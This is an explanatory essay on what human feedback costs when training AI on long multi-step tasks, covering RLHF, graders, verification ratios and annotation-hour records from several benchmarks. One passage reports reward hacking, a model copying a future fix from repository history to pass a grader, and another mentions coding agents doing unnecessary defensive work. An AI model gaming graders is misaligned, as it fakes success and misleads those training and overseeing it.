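# The cost of human feedback on hard multi-step tasks, and when verification doubles the labour

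## How human feedback trains a model, and where the hours go

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues documents fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers address this in a second stage, post-training, much of which relies on human feedback, meaning any human work that goes into teaching a model. People write sample answers, pick the better of two outputs, score outputs, mark individual steps of a solution as right or wrong, and write tasks and ways to score them.

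The cost of a piece of feedback depends mostly on how long it takes to give. Picking the better of two short video clips takes a few seconds. Deciding whether a model has properly prepared a quarterly business review, with a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck that agree with one another, can take a trained person most of a day, and then somebody has to check that person's judgement. This leads to the rule of thumb that verification doubles the labour on hard multi-step work. Whether the rule holds depends partly on what counts as verification, because the word covers two different jobs.

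### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in three steps to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.
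2. Contractors looked at several of the model's own answers to one prompt and ranked them. The team then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model gave each answer a number, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

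The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. It turns scores into predictions by assuming that the chance of a person preferring answer *A* to answer *B* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the leader about 73%. Training nudges the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. In the third step the algorithm maximises that score minus a penalty:

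$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as π drifts from π₀. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and strong enough optimisation will find answers that it scores too highly.

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing more good ones: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The method also saves labour because it uses human hours only in the first two steps. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in the third step had no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors.

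### When a judgement took seconds

Early results suggested that human feedback took very little human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices and scored the robot's attempts as it practised. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reported that this took about 900 bits of feedback and under an hour of human time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

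The researchers supplied the backflip judgements themselves, so that hour came from people who knew exactly what they wanted. Contractors did much the same work on most of the other tasks after reading a description of a sentence or two, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Except for very short clips, the time a person needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, so the researchers kept the clips short.

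Nobody in this set-up checked the labels one by one. The reward model was fitted on the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, and training treated the errors as noise.

InstructGPT, five years later, applied similar principles on a larger scale. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, so reading one prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Quality control came mostly before the labelling, through a screening test and detailed instructions, with a shared chat room for questions. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons still had only one labeller, "for cost reasons". That was probably sensible, because preferences are partly taste and a careless ranking among 33,000 prompts does little damage.

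A single item can now take an expert a working day to label. In *OSWorld-Pro*, an NVIDIA project (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent 5 to 20 hours labelling one model attempt at one computer task.

### Tasks with graders

In the method that now absorbs much of the expert labour, a person writes a task and a grader once, and the grader then scores every attempt without further human help. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts. The task is an instruction plus whatever decides success. The grader may be a software test, a reference answer, or another model that applies a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The reinforcement learning (RL) environment is the software setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository with a bug or a working imitation of Excel in which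 the model has to build a table of revenue by region.

During training, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. The grader scores each one, and the algorithm strengthens whatever the better attempts did differently. If every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

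Lambert explains that comparisons work best when they concern outputs of the model in training or a close relative, so a batch collected on last year's model loses value. But a task with a sound grader stays useful for any model for which it is still difficult, which helps explain why laboratories will pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for one.

Programming came first because code is easy to test, while a financial analysis or advertising copy has no such test. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to describe exhaustively what good work in their field consists of, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people on a project run by the data company Mercor. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer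 to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Reuse on this scale makes errors much more serious than they were in RLHF. If a contractor ranks two poems carelessly, the reward model loses one comparison in many thousands, but if an expert writes a wrong answer key, the grader repeats the mistake on every rollout and trains the model towards it. Even a correct key can leave gaps that let models score without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. One of the interviewees described a model that could look ahead in a code repository's history and copy the eventual fix. Closing such gaps takes repeated rounds of testing.

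### One item from start to finish

Companies that make training data publish little about their procedures. Benchmark projects, which build tasks to measure models, publish more and often hire the same vendors. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can tell successful computer work from unsuccessful work. One of its items concerns a logo made with two drawing programs.

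For each item, an annotator first writes two nearly identical instructions that differ in a requirement affecting success. In one item, the first instruction asks for a triangle in the finished logo, among other things. The annotator then carries out both instructions on a real computer while software records every click and screen. Each recording is an example of success when paired with its own instruction and an example of failure, often a subtle one, when paired with the other. In the logo item, the mismatched recording runs to 115 steps and ends with a neatly coloured, properly exported design that contains a pentagon instead of the requested triangle. Both the writing and the solving count as production.

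The work is then verified through review. One reviewer checks its quality, a later stage rechecks the evidence, and a separate pass classifies the mistake behind each failure. Suppliers of training tasks sometimes add a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the first answer. Barber and Denain heard that this is done because a task that a model fails every time may be either very hard or impossible, and a second person's success shows that it is possible.

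When reviewers find fault, the author revises. The time spent revising could count as production, because the author is writing, or as verification, because the review made the rewrite necessary. Which category is used can considerably change any tally of verification hours.

When people dispute a fault instead of fixing it, someone has to arbitrate. Lù and colleagues started with 850 candidate examples of success. Review passed 388, arbitration approved another 135, and the team dropped the remaining 327 because nobody could resolve doubts about them. Arbitration adds to the hours spent on verification, and the dropped examples had already taken hours to produce.

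Buyers of commercial data then check it again. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, where the first batch is largely for calibration and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early material.

The last stage is grading what the model does with the finished item. An automatic grader takes almost no human time, but a grading script is hard to write for tasks with many valid outcomes. Two spreadsheets can list the same records in a different order, for example, and two different logos can both satisfy a client. People can grade such cases one at a time, but this takes a lot of time when each attempt runs to hundreds of screenshots.

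### The two jobs called verification

"Verification" can mean checking the data that people made (whether the task is feasible, the answer key correct and the label right) or checking what the model produced. Checking data takes labour once per item or revision, while checking model outputs by hand takes it on every attempt. At five hours a judgement, the low end of the NVIDIA figures, marking 64 rollouts of a single task would take 320 hours, so training at scale needs automatic graders or reward models.

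The NVIDIA project includes both jobs, one as part of the other. Wang and colleagues wanted to know where models go wrong in long computer tasks, so they needed judgements of each step as well as the result. Models did most of the task writing and split each task into subgoals, while people threw out unclear tasks and corrected the subgoals. Annotators then went through recordings of model attempts, which averaged 55 steps. For every step they recorded which subgoal the model was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. That comes to about 220 labels per task, so each label still takes only minutes even though the whole task has become labour-intensive.

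This labelling checks the model's work, but the labels may be wrong, so a second person has to check them. The team first planned for a reviewer to read the annotator's labels and comment on them. Reviewers were good at pinpointing particular faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such a long piece of work. The team therefore had each reviewer repeat the labelling of the whole attempt without seeing the annotator's version, and software then showed where the two differed. If they disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back for rework.

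When a person's judgement is itself the feedback, as with a ranking or a step label, it makes sense to count the time spent making it as production and the time a second person spends checking it as verification. Marking a model's attempt at an existing task is also verification, but of the model's work rather than a person's, and those hours should be recorded separately.

### Why the tasks keep getting longer

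Laboratories take on these costs because models have already learned most of what they can from short tasks. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter article from the period of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, reported that the market for human-written answers to ordinary instructions was already shrinking, because the best models were more reliable than people on all but the most niche topics. Demand was moving to preferences, evaluation and harder material. A hard task may not stay hard for long either. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what such work pays, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer in half an hour. A model learns little from a task it nearly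 always solves, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that around 70% might be the pass rate at which to discard a task.

Long tasks are difficult in a different way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of the situation, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. Many short exercises give little practice in any of these. By a measure the same paper cites, the length of task that models complete with 50% success, counted in human working time, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is more than a threefold increase each year, and training tasks have to lengthen too if models are to keep learning from them.

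Buyers also want tasks that cover whole pieces of work. The suppliers Barber and Denain interviewed expected the growth to come from office workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or turning a brief into slides, and from complete jobs that span several applications. Coding tasks are also moving from fixing one bug towards an engineer's full routine, which includes using an issue tracker and working around colleagues' code. Passing the tests is only part of that job, because two solutions can both pass while one is plainly better engineered, and it takes a skilled engineer to tell which.

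## The arithmetic: why cost rises with task length and when checking doubles it

A usable training item costs more than the hours its author spent on it. Other people spend time checking it, and some items fail the check after the hours have gone. One formula covers both:

$$\text{hours per usable item} = \frac{\text{production hours} \times (1 + \text{verification ratio})}{\text{yield}}$$

Production hours cover writing, solving and first judgements, as before. The verification ratio is the hours of checking per hour of production, so a ratio of 1 means checking doubles the labour. Yield is the share of items that pass checking and go into use.

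If an expert takes 8 hours to write and solve a task, checking takes another 8, and 80% of tasks pass, each usable task takes 8 × 2 / 0.8 = 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $2,000, compared with $800 for an unchecked task. For 10,000 tasks, checking raises the cost from $8 million to $20 million and the labour from 80,000 hours to 200,000, or about 100 people working full time for a year.

This comparison makes checking look a little more expensive than it is. If the rejected fifth really was bad, 10,000 unchecked tasks include only 8,000 good ones, at $1,000 per good task, and the buyer doesn't know which they are. Checking adds another $1,000 per good task to identify them.

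Low yield can add as much labour as a high ratio. The AgentHorizon team kept 523 of its 850 candidate examples, or 62%, which would raise the hours per usable example by about 63% even if review took no time. *Calpric* (2020), which paid crowdworkers to label privacy policies, accepted about 73% of its labels, so it had to request 42 each round to get 30. Rejected candidates also raise the cost when software does the checking. Automated verification in *AgentFrontier* (2025) cost about 18 cents per candidate question, and a third of the candidates passed, so verification cost about 54 cents for each question that passed.

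The formula assumes that every item gets a full check, including the items that fail. A team can reduce the labour by running a quick check before the full one. If a half-hour screen caught all the bad tasks in the example above, only the remaining 80% would need the 8-hour check, and the labour would fall from 20 hours to about 18.6. Rejecting bad ideas before anyone builds them would save much more, because it also avoids the production hours.

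### How the ratio gets to 1

The most direct way to double the labour is to have a second person solve the task blind, although this repeats only the solving. If an author spends 3 hours writing a task and 5 solving it, and the second person also needs 5, the ratio of checking to original labour is 5/8, or about 0.6. It reaches 1 if the second person needs 6.5 hours and comparing the two answers takes another 1.5. Needing 6.5 hours is plausible for somebody who didn't write the task.

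A team can also reserve blind solves for tasks that the model always fails, which is the use Barber and Denain heard about. If those tasks make up a fifth of the total, blind solving adds only about 0.13 to the average ratio. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet work, took this approach. Human solvers completed selected tasks to show that they were solvable, while two finance professionals reviewed every task. A failed blind solve proves much less than a successful one, because the second person may have made a mistake.

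For judgements, unlike tasks, asking two people almost automatically gives a ratio of 1. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary defensive work coding agents do, had two experts separately label each record of an agent's work. The experts then compared their labels and reviewed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. If this second step takes each expert a tenth as long as the labelling did, the ratio is 1.2.

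Several partial reviews can double the labour even if nobody redoes the work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step marking of mathematical solutions, the data company Turing put each set of annotations through three rounds of human review, and the researchers also did spot checks. If each review took 30% as long as the original annotation and the spot checks took another 10%, checking would take as much labour as annotating, a ratio of 1.

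Later reviews don't take much less work than the first, because each reviewer has to understand the item from scratch. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

### When an answer is hard to find but quick to check

In many tasks the ratio is far from 1. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He considers the best tasks for training to be those with an objectively right answer and a check that takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality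 closely and can rank answers by how good they are.

Wei also describes tasks with near-symmetry, where checking takes about as long as solving, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or following somebody else's data-processing code. This is the closest published match to the rule that verification doubles the labour, which has no clear originator. Wei doesn't offer it as a general rule, and he lists other tasks that take much longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a diet that anyone could propose in one sentence would take years to test.

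These cases differ mostly in how much of the solver's time went on search. A sudoku solver spends most of the time on candidates that turn out wrong, and the checker never has to look at them. Somebody adding two long numbers has no dead ends, so the checker has to repeat every step. Suppose someone spends 7 hours of an 8-hour task finding a software fault and 1 hour fixing it. Checking the fix might take an hour, for a ratio of about 0.13. But if the 8 hours went into building a financial model in which every cell depends on a choice or a source, a careful checker has to go through the cells, and the ratio approaches 1.

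A good layout can help the checker. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), four annotators corrected an AI system's readings of chemical diagrams, with each extracted reaction drawn next to the original. They later annotated the same diagrams from scratch. Correcting was about 24 minutes faster per diagram, even though the annotators already knew the diagrams when they annotated them from scratch.

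People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a thorough set of tests for a program. Each new answer then takes almost no work to check, but somebody has to write the key or the tests, and somebody else has to make sure they are right. For a training task, the verification hours go into this advance work.

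Software tests need particular care. A test suite has to reject every wrong program that a model might produce over thousands of attempts, including ones that exploit gaps in the tests, whereas a reviewer only has to judge the program in front of them. A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee, because it accepts only proofs in which every step follows. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended, but that takes far less time than reading a long proof. The doubling rule therefore applies less to formal mathematics than to almost any other hard intellectual work.

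Research on supervising advanced AI often starts from the hope that most tasks resemble the sudoku. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the common theme of this work as the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation. That is much less certain for long office tasks where the checker has no search to skip and there is no single right answer.

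### Why long tasks need more checking

Longer tasks obviously take longer to check. They also need more checking per hour of work, because small chances of error add up. If each step has a chance *e* of containing a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that an *n*-step solution contains at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With a 1% error rate per step, a 10-step solution contains a mistake about 10% of the time, a 50-step solution about 39% of the time, and a 200-step solution about 87% of the time. For the 50-step figure to fall to 5%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.1%.

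If a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, the error rate drops to 0.1% per step. About 5% of the 50-step solutions then still contain a mistake, compared with 18% of the 200-step solutions. A second review that caught 90% of the remaining mistakes would reduce that 18% to about 2%. If each full review takes half as long as production, meeting a 5% standard requires a ratio of checking time to production time of 0.5 for the 50-step task and 1 for the 200-step task. Checking can therefore double the labour as tasks get longer, even when each review is much quicker than the work.

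Real mistakes cluster in the work of careless people and in the hard parts of a task, so they affect fewer items than independent mistakes would at the same average error rate. People also fix some of their own slips, and some slips don't affect the result. The error rate can change during a task. In Hard2Verify, models usually began a solution correctly and started to go wrong after a few steps, so a reviewer who skimmed the opening would overestimate the quality of the solution.

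A mistake can do more damage under outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, because one wrong figure in the chain can make the answer key wrong and spoil the whole task. Under process supervision, which scores each step, a wrong label mostly affects only its own step. The NVIDIA project described earlier collected about 220 labels per task. At a 1% error rate, nearly nine tasks in ten would contain a wrong label, but the average would be only about two per task, which a training algorithm can probably tolerate. The project's 5% threshold for rework allowed for errors on that scale.

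### What a second opinion buys

For a yes/no judgement, the value of extra labels is easy to calculate. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the accuracy of a majority vote among 2*N* + 1 people who are each right with probability *p* and err independently:

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^i$$

The index *i* counts the wrong labels, so the sum covers every case in which right labels outnumber wrong ones. If three people are each 80% accurate, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4%, which makes the vote 89.6% accurate.

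Nobody needs to pay for the third label on every item, because when two people agree, a third can't change the result. Two people at 80% disagree 32% of the time, so asking for a third only then costs 2.32 labels per item on average. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, describe this as a common policy in crowdsourcing. The results for other levels of skill are:

| Accuracy of one person | Labels per item | Accuracy of the vote |
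|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.48 | 64.8% |
| 70% | 2.42 | 78.4% |
| 80% | 2.32 | 89.6% |
| 90% | 2.18 | 97.2% |

At 80% accuracy, a verification ratio of 1.32 roughly halves the errors. Using up to five people and stopping as soon as three agree raises accuracy to 94.2% and takes an average of 3.63 labels per item. Extra opinions help least when people are nearly guessing, because even three of them together remain unreliable.

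Another option is to discard every item on which the first two people disagree. Two people who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of items and are right about 94% of those. Each item needs two labels and only 68% of items are kept, so this takes 2.94 labels per item kept. Calpric used a version of this policy by default. It suits projects where items are cheap, but it also removes the most contentious items, which may be the most useful for training a model.

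All of this assumes that people make mistakes independently. Two accountants who learned the same wrong convention will agree on the same wrong answer. Mixed skill also weakens the case for voting. By Sheng and colleagues' formula, a majority vote among three people who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best of them alone. A project that can identify its best expert may do better to give that person more of the work.

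Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers than when the answer is yes or no. If two experts separately calculate that a company is worth $41.7 million, they are unlikely to have both got there by unrelated mistakes. This is why a blind solve that matches the answer key can be such strong evidence that the key is right.

### The case for labelling more items once

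Every repeated label uses money that could have paid for a new example. Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off on 12 real datasets, using simulated workers and a fixed labelling budget. Even when the workers were right only 55% of the time, relabelling produced a better classifier (a model that sorts examples into categories) on just 5 of the 12 datasets.

Whether relabelling helped depended on the classifier, the budget and the workers' accuracy. Very flexible classifiers gained more from relabelling because they tend to memorise wrong labels, while simple ones averaged the errors out. With workers at 75% accuracy, relabelling did better at first, but labelling everything once overtook it at a budget of around 60,000 labels, because by then there were enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. With workers at 55%, the crossover came at around 4,000. When workers were excellent,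 labelling once always did better.

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) present an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with a model's predictions, so no example needs a second label. They found that if unlabelled examples are free and workers are good enough, a fixed budget is best spent labelling as many examples as possible once each. But *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling appears vital once more than 20% of labels are wrong.

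The condition about free examples is the important one for expert work. Sheng and colleagues separate the cost of obtaining an item from the cost of labelling it:

$$\text{total cost} = C_U \times \text{items} + C_L \times \text{labels}$$

Here *C_U* is the cost of one unlabelled item and *C_L* the cost of one label. When items are free, five labels cost five times as much as one. But if an item takes 7 hours to prepare and 1 hour to judge, five judgements bring the total from 8 hours to 12, an increase of only 50%. In their experiments with workers who were 60% accurate and items that cost three times as much as labels, five labels per item beat one on nearly every dataset.

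The argument for single labels therefore works well for preferences and step labels, since a model can generate more outputs to judge with almost no human labour, but it works badly for handmade tasks. Lin and colleagues make an exception for test sets, where they say accuracy is paramount, and an answer key in reinforcement learning is in effect a small test set that the model attempts many times.

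These experiments used small classifiers and mostly simulated errors, so we shouldn't assume the crossover points hold for language models. The basic trade-off between more labels and better ones doesn't depend on those details.

### Spot checks and planted questions

A team that can't check every task can check a sample. Blind-solving one task in ten adds at most 0.1 to the verification ratio and is a good way to catch a bad batch or contractor. If 20% of a contractor's tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 will include at least one faulty task about 99% of the time, but that falls to about 64% if only 5% are faulty.

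A spot check removes faulty tasks only from the sample. If 2,000 tasks out of 10,000 are faulty, checking a random 1,000 removes about 200 of them and leaves 1,800 behind. The team then knows roughly how bad its data is, and can retrain people or reject the batch.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) notes that random double-checking reduces errors but that looking for likely mistakes is more effective. Sheng and colleagues had earlier found that their classifiers averaged 73.7% accuracy over 12 datasets when they spread extra labels evenly, and 79.5% when they picked items that were uncertain according to both the existing labels and a model. In the long run, a cruder method that picked the items with the most mixed labels did worse than spreading labels evenly, because it kept returning to the same few items and never revisited those where everyone had agreed on the wrong answer.

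Planted questions, whose answers the project already knows, check the worker rather than each item. For short labels, planting one item in 20 adds only about 5% to the labour. Planted questions are impractical for day-long tasks. Twenty planted tasks of 8 hours each would take an expert four weeks, and would measure that person's accuracy only to within about 9 percentage points either way (one standard error, for someone who is 80% accurate). Planted questions also can't check an author who is inventing new tasks, because there is no known answer to compare with.

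### Fewer lessons per hour

Marking the model's rollouts by hand soon costs far more than checking the data. If a task gets 64 rollouts and a person needs 2 hours to mark each one, one pass through the task takes 128 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $12,800, more than six times what it cost to build and check the task in the example above. One pass through 10,000 such tasks would take 1.28 million hours. An automatic grader that takes 20 hours to write and test saves that much marking time by the tenth rollout.

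Long tasks give fewer learning signals per hour. In 2017, contractors comparing short video clips could produce at least 700 judgements an hour. A person who needs two hours per attempt produces half a judgement an hour, and a simple pass or fail carries no more information than one comparison of clips. Marking each step recovers some of the lost detail, which is a large part of the appeal of process supervision.

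Forecasters of AI progress have a more general version of this argument. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computing needed to train AI that would transform the economy. Her formula includes the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience a model has to process to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

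*F* is the computation the model uses per second of experience, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, *P* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and *K* and *α* are constants that determine how many horizons' worth of data a model of that size needs. If the other terms are fixed, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much experience. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of a ten-hour video game, which would take ten billion hours to play a billion times, whereas a model can practise predicting the next word billions of times without difficulty.

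*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) provides some experimental support. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train models to recognise handwritten digits, and varied the horizon from 1 step to 256 by changing how far back the algorithm spread the credit for each reward. With a longer horizon, an action gets credit or blame for rewards it had nothing to do with, which adds noise to the updates. In theory, the noise has a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon, and averaging it away takes proportionally more data. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy did rise roughly linearly with the horizon, though the fit was worse at short horizons. The horizon mostly changed how much training a model of a given size needed, and had much less effect on how that requirement grew with model size.

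Under a linear law of this kind, the total experience needed grows in proportion to task length, so the number of tasks stays about the same while each one gets longer. Tasks that are ten times as long therefore need only about ten times the hours of human labour.

But the digits were a very artificial case. Each one was independent of the last, so the model never had to explore or deal with the results of an earlier choice, as an agent building a spreadsheet does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments, which is a reason not to extend the line to office work. In theory, the effect of task length could also be weaker. Wang (2020) proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that for problems small enough to write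 out as a table, the number of samples need only grow with the logarithm of the horizon. But results like this usually count whole episodes, and a person still needs longer to judge a longer episode.

Cotra lists several reasons why the effective horizon may be much shorter than the task. People can reward behaviour now that they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Models may also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. And only a small part of a skill may require long practice. She imagines a robot learning to walk and to keep going left. Walking is complicated but gives quick feedback, while keeping left is simple but gives feedback only after 10,000 steps. If learning to walk takes a million examples and learning the direction takes a thousand, the average horizon is about 11 steps. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota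 2 played strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a typical game lasts around 20.

The strongest reason to expect savings is pretraining. It exposes a language model to a great deal of text about accounting and spreadsheets, so the model may need only a modest number of long examples to learn how to keep a large job on track. Hilton and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and say that pretrained ones should need less experience. The length of tasks that models can complete has also grown rapidly, which suggests that laboratories have not needed billions of long examples.

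Transfer from pretraining reduces the number of tasks a laboratory has to buy, but not the time it takes to write or check each one. It may even raise the verification ratio, since each task matters more when there are fewer. A laboratory that needs 1,000 tasks can spend the full 20 hours on each, for a total of 20,000 hours, which is a quarter of what 10,000 unchecked tasks would take.

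## Records of the time it takes to build and check expert tasks

The ratios so far have come mostly from worked examples, because few projects publish separate figures for building and checking. The most detailed record comes from AgentHorizon, the benchmark of computer tasks with nearly identical pairs of instructions. The data company Turing did the annotation for Lù and colleagues and reported the time that each stage took for 850 recordings:

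| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction and recording the task | 4.00 | 3,400 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 |
| Review of mistake categories | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 | 1,020 |
| Total | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

The three reviews total 3.15 hours per recording. The verification ratio is therefore 3.15/4.00, or 0.79, which means that checking nearly doubled the labour.

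The ratio depends a little on whether the review of mistake categories counts as checking or production. In that review, people confirmed that a recording failed the other instruction in its pair and labelled the kind of failure. The finished benchmark includes those labels, so the review's 15 minutes could count as production, which would lower the ratio to 0.68.

### Four hours of work for a 12-minute recording

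The recordings last 166 hours altogether, or about 12 minutes each. For every minute of recording, annotators worked for about 20 minutes and reviewers for another 16.

The annotators probably spent most of their four hours on preparation. They had to invent the paired instructions and use accounts created for the project, and they weren't allowed to use AI to create tasks.

The first review took 1.7 hours, even though a reviewer could watch the whole recording in 12 minutes. A reviewer has to establish that nothing went wrong, including things the instruction didn't cover. In one mismatched item, a project-management job is done properly except that a message goes to the wrong Slack channel. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the instruction with individual steps, and the median item has 121 steps.

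The original estimate for the whole project was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. Lù and colleagues explain that calibration, getting annotators and reviewers to apply the same standards, led to extra review passes. The extra review can't explain the whole overrun, because annotation alone took 3,400 hours, which is 1,440 hours (73%) more than the estimate for the whole project. Unless the estimate covered fewer recordings, annotators also took much longer than planned.

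Only 523 of the 850 examples of success passed review, so each usable one took 11.6 hours of labour, nearly three times the hours of annotation. All 850 examples of failure passed, because a flawed recording of one task can still be a good example of failing another. Counting both kinds, the project produced 1,373 usable items at 4.4 hours each. Pairing the instructions therefore saved a lot of labour, although these figures exclude the hours spent on some earlier pairs that the team dropped because both instructions meant the same thing.

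Review took 2,677.5 hours, but Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent annotators agreed, so we don't know how many errors remained.

### Other projects that separate building from checking

*ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ratios of checking time to building time for a benchmark that tests whether models can translate code from one data-science library to another. An annotator took about 20 minutes to build a short task, and checking it took another 15 (a ratio of 0.75). Tasks that covered a whole project took 1.5 hours to build and 1 hour to check (0.67). At $24 an hour, building and checking cost about $14 for a short task and $60 for a project task.

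In ORCA, a second annotator checked the tests by writing deliberately wrong programs to see whether the tests would reject them, and correct programs that worked differently to see whether the tests would accept them. This annotator then wrote extra tests for unusual inputs. If the two annotators disagreed about a task, they discussed it, and senior experts settled any remaining disagreements.

The arithmetic in the previous section suggested that longer tasks need more checking per hour of production, but in ORCA they got slightly less. One possible reason is that a long task requires one-time setup work from its author, such as building a database and software environment, which a checker can reuse. Another is that the longer tasks got less checking than they needed. Annotators initially disagreed about 10.3% of the project tasks, compared with 6.8% of the short ones. With only two kinds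 of task to compare, it's hard to tell why the ratio fell.

The ratio was much lower for *MedCTA*, a benchmark for AI agents that use medical tools. *MedCTA* (2026) reports 72 hours for selecting cases and drafting questions, 164 hours for working out the correct sequence of tool calls, and 85 hours for clinicians' verification and final formatting checks. That gives a ratio of 85/236, or 0.36.

But much of the second stage also involved checking. An AI model drafted the sequences of tool calls, and people then corrected redundant steps, invalid settings and unsupported reasoning. Counting all 164 hours as verification would give a ratio of about 3.5, but it would overstate the checking, because the annotators also ran the tools and recorded the results. As models draft more of the material, more of the human work in production becomes checking, and the ratio becomes less meaningful. Total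 human hours per usable item is a measure that avoids this problem.

Hours can also understate what checking costs, because reviewers are often more senior than the people they review. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice for ordinary people in China, gives a clear example with short items. Sixteen undergraduates spent 80 hours writing 800 requests for advice, at $7 an hour. Two experts with master's degrees in law then spent 30 hours deciding which requests contained enough information to answer, at $15 an hour. The ratio was 0.38 in hours but 0.80 in money, since:

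$$\text{ratio in money} = \text{ratio in hours} \times \frac{\text{reviewer's hourly pay}}{\text{author's hourly pay}}$$

By the same formula, if AgentHorizon's reviewers earned 27% more per hour than its annotators, its ratio of checking to building would be 0.79 in hours but 1 in wages. Checking can therefore double a project's wage bill without doubling its labour.

### What a second solution costs

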